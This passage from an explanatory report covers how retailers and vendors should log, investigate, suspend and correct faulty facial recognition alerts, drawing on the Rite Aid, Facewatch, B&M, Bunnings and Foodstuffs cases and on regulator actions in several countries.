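| Log incidents | Records each alert, its outcome and what staff did | Records the software version, threshold and score |
| Investigate | Establishes what happened to the customer | Establishes whether the software or its settings changed |
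| Suspend | Stops acting on alerts at the affected shop | Restores the earlier version, for every customer with the fault |
| Recheck decisions | Lists everyone it acted against since the fault began | Works out which other customers had the fault |
| Tell people | Contacts those affected, or posts a notice | Tells the other deployers |
| Correct and restart | Retests in the shop and approves the restart | Repairs and tests the software |

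The investigator should not work for the department that runs the system or depends on its results. At Rite Aid, that department told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and an investigation might have required it to explain why.

It is harder to suspend facial recognition for one group of customers than for one shop. If false alerts mostly affect Black women, the software can't exempt them without first classifying every customer by race and sex. The deployer could instead stop matching customers against the watchlist photos of Black women, but this also treats people differently by race and needs legal advice. It is usually better to raise the match threshold for everyone or switch off the function.

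### When a contract leaves responsibility unclear

Facewatch supplies British shops with face recognition and a shared watchlist, an arrangement that can make it unclear which company is responsible for a mistake. The blog post *Facial Recognition in Shops* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes how staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in London removed a customer, Warren Rajah, after an alert about someone else. Sainsbury's said the technology had not failed, and Facewatch also blamed human error in the shop.

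In Cardiff, a B&M employee told Byron Long in front of other customers that he was barred for stealing £75 of goods. Shipton (2026), in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused*, reports that video showed he had paid for the £7 packet of cat treats he took. The software had probably recognised Long correctly, but the accusation attached to his photo was false. Facewatch said the shops' authorised users must confirm that their submissions are accurate.

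An incident log that has a box only for "false match" would miss both cases, so it should record which part of the system failed:

| What failed | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The software matched two different people | The Black woman at Rite Aid | Remove the photo or raise the threshold |
| The watchlist entry was false | Byron Long | Have a second person check the evidence before adding anyone |
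| Staff approached someone the alert wasn't about | Warren Rajah | Compare the customer with the live picture before speaking |

Facewatch suspended the user who had submitted Long's entry. In the replies to Long that Shipton quotes, the companies don't mention checking that user's other entries, although the same carelessness could have put other innocent people on the list.

When a contract doesn't say who must act, the company that can stop the harm soonest should do so and argue about the cost later. A shop doesn't need the vendor's permission to tell its staff to ignore alerts. If an entry in a shared watchlist is faulty, the vendor should suspend it everywhere, because the other shops can't see the evidence behind it. The shopper should have to complain only once, to the company whose staff approached him.

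It is better to settle the vendor's responsibilities in the contract. Rite Aid's first vendor had disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification, which left the chain to deal with errors alone and with little information. The FTC's order requires future contracts to give Rite Aid everything it needs to assess the system. Other buyers should ask for the same, plus advance notice of updates and the right to return to the previous version.

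### An update that doubles the alerts

Suppose a shop averages 20 alerts a week, of which 16 are correct and four are false (the figures are invented). The vendor updates the software on a Monday, and by Sunday the shop has had 40 alerts. Chance alone would produce 40 or more alerts in fewer than one week in 10,000.

The deployer first checks whether more visitors, new names on the watchlist, or one bad photo explains the rise in alerts. If none of them does, it runs its fixed set of test pairs through the new version to see whether the scores have shifted. But scores may have risen for pairs of photos of the same person as well as for pairs showing different people, so the test doesn't show how many of the extra alerts are correct.

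The number of correct alerts can't exceed the number of visits by listed people. If an earlier test with volunteers showed that the old version recognised 90% of listed people, its 16 correct alerts came from about 18 visits, so even a perfect new version could have given only about 18.

| Share the old version recognised | Visits by listed people | Most correct alerts possible | Fewest false alerts among the 40 |
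|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 18 | 18 | 22 |
| 50% | 32 | 32 | 8 |

In the first row, false alerts have risen from four a week to at least 22, so the threshold has in effect become looser. In the second, the update might have doubled both correct and false alerts, so the share that are false would be unchanged. A deployer that never measured how many listed people its system missed can't tell which row applies. The calculation also assumes that listed people visit as often as before.

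The vendor can run the old and new versions on the same camera feed for a few days. It can then investigate the alerts that only the new version produces, using evidence other than the faces.

The shop has to decide what to do in the meantime. Over three days at the new rate, it would get about 17 alerts, and nine or more could be false. If staff stopped approaching people, they would fail to act on about seven correct alerts. When an alert can get a customer thrown out or reported to the police, the shop should suspend use of the alerts before investigating. It doesn't need to if the vendor can restore the old version within an hour, because that brings back the old error rate and keeps the correct alerts. Microsoft's Standard requires its teams to work out in advance how long such a rollback takes.

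A suspension is riskier for a shop with a history of assaults on staff. The shop could keep alerts for the few people with a record of violence, and tell staff to keep their distance from anyone flagged. It could also log alerts without acting on them, to give the investigator more evidence. This logging still scans customers' faces for no protective purpose, so it needs an end date.

Once the vendor has corrected the threshold, the shop should retest the system with volunteers before restarting it. A first day without false alerts is weak evidence that the correction worked, since a shop that averages four false alerts a week has none on more than half of all days. If the system can't find enough of the listed people at any threshold that keeps false alerts below the limit, the deployer should withdraw it.

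### Rechecking decisions and telling people

The recheck has to go back to the day the fault began. If the shop in the first row of the table took three weeks to notice, it had 120 alerts in that time, at least 66 of them false. The shop should start with the people it banned or reported to the police. If staff added new photos of wrongly matched customers to the watchlist, the shop also has to delete those photos, or they will cause more alerts after the repair.

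A shop won't know many of the people affected. By July 2020, most entries on Rite Aid's watchlist had no name. A shop therefore has reason to give people written notice on the spot, as the FTC's order requires, stating when and where the alert occurred, what staff did in response, and how to complain. If it didn't do this, it can post a notice at the door and online with the dates of the fault and an address for questions.

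People who are wrongly flagged shouldn't have to hand over more personal data than necessary to clear their names. Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport and a photo of his face to prove he was not on its list, according to SmarterArticles. The shop's own record of the alert could have shown whose photo had triggered it. Sainsbury's offered him a £75 voucher, and B&M offered Long £25. A useful remedy would also include lifting the ban, deleting the entry, correcting anything the shop had told the police or other shops, and confirming the mistake in writing.

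### Why faults go unreported and systems keep running

People can't complain about a system they don't know exists. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid told employees not to reveal to customers or the media that it used face recognition. Openness helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. In the New Zealand supermarket trial, only 67% of surveyed customers knew that their shop was using face recognition, according to Sagen's *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*.

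The mildest errors are the least visible. Suppose 100 customers trigger false alerts, and staff quietly watch 60 of them and ask 40 to leave. If two-thirds of those 40 know about the cameras and a quarter of those who know complain, the shop receives about seven complaints. It can't multiply its complaints by 14 to find the number of false alerts, because it doesn't know any of these shares.

The company also has reasons not to look for errors. It benefits from fewer thefts, while customers bear most of the harm from false alerts. According to the FTC, an internal presentation in favour of expanding Rite Aid's system listed a single risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance". Recording outcomes could also create evidence against the company.

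Managers may also be slow to turn a system off for a respectable reason, because they believe it keeps staff safe. *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, reports that New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, found that the supermarket trial reduced harmful behaviour, especially serious violence. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2025) advises some caution about the results. Since a manager who holds this belief will hesitate, someone else should have the authority to turn the system off.

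### Outside audit, published figures and regulators

Outside auditors are less likely to overlook a fault that would embarrass the company, but they can't rely on its records alone. Because two-thirds of Rite Aid's alerts were unresolved, an auditor could not have calculated an error rate from the records. She would have had to run a test with volunteers, as the National Physical Laboratory did, and count the staff's mistakes as well as the software's.

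The FTC's order requires independent assessors only for information security and leaves Rite Aid to test its own biometric systems. The rules for those assessors would suit a face recognition audit well. The FTC approves the assessor, who can't rely mainly on what managers say and must explain why the evidence is sufficient. By contrast, Foodstuffs North Island, which ran the New Zealand trial, paid the analytics firm that evaluated the trial, according to Sagen.

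Publishing error figures is cheaper and lets outsiders compare companies, if the records behind the figures are good. Sagen criticises the focus on an estimated 13 failures of human review in the New Zealand trial, because store notes left another 104 cases unclear. She counts all 117 as potential failures. The records don't show how many of the 104 were failures, so the failure rate lies somewhere between 0.7% and 6.7% of the 1,736 alerts she cites. A company should publish its error rate per alert, not per face scanned, along with the number of unresolved alerts.

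The Commissioner's inquiry found that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act because of its safeguards, including checks by two trained staff and the deletion of almost all images within a minute. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner also identified improvements that Foodstuffs would have to make before expanding the system or keeping it permanently. Foodstuffs North Island (2026) says in its own privacy assessment that its shops intend to continue.

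A regulator can order a company to stop, which neither an auditor nor a newspaper can do, but it usually acts late. *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology* (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026) reports that the Australian hardware chain Bunnings used face recognition from November 2018 to November 2021. Australia's Privacy Commissioner ruled against the chain in November 2024, and a tribunal partly overturned that ruling in February 2026, more than four years after the chain had stopped using the technology.

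The tribunal accepted that serious threats to staff and customers justified Bunnings collecting facial data without consent (National Law Review, *Mixed Blessings*, 2026). But it upheld the findings that Bunnings had not properly notified customers and should have carried out a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment, according to the OAIC, the Australian privacy regulator. A similar case against Kmart is still under review, with hearings due in early 2027 (OAIC, *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*).

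British customers have also waited for regulators to act. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, was still seeking information from B&M and Facewatch in February 2026, ten months after staff accused Long. Until a regulator decides, a wrongly accused customer depends on the companies' own complaints process. After staff at a Budgens shop wrongly told a former police officer to leave, a lawyer for Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that published *Ex-police officer wrongly flagged as a shoplifter in shop using facial recognition*, complained that there was no standard of proof or appeals process.

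Regulators can act sooner if they examine a system before it spreads. In April 2026, Québec's privacy regulator found that the supermarket chain Metro had shown a need for a face recognition pilot in up to ten shops, although it considered the evidence of accuracy thin. According to National Law Review's *The CAI’s Facial Recognition Ruling* (2026), Metro must report to the regulator for two years, and a separate ruling still forbids the pilot without customers' express consent unless a court overturns that ruling. If the pilot goes ahead and the reports have to include the outcome of every alert, the regulator could find a fault while it affects at most ten shops instead of hundreds.
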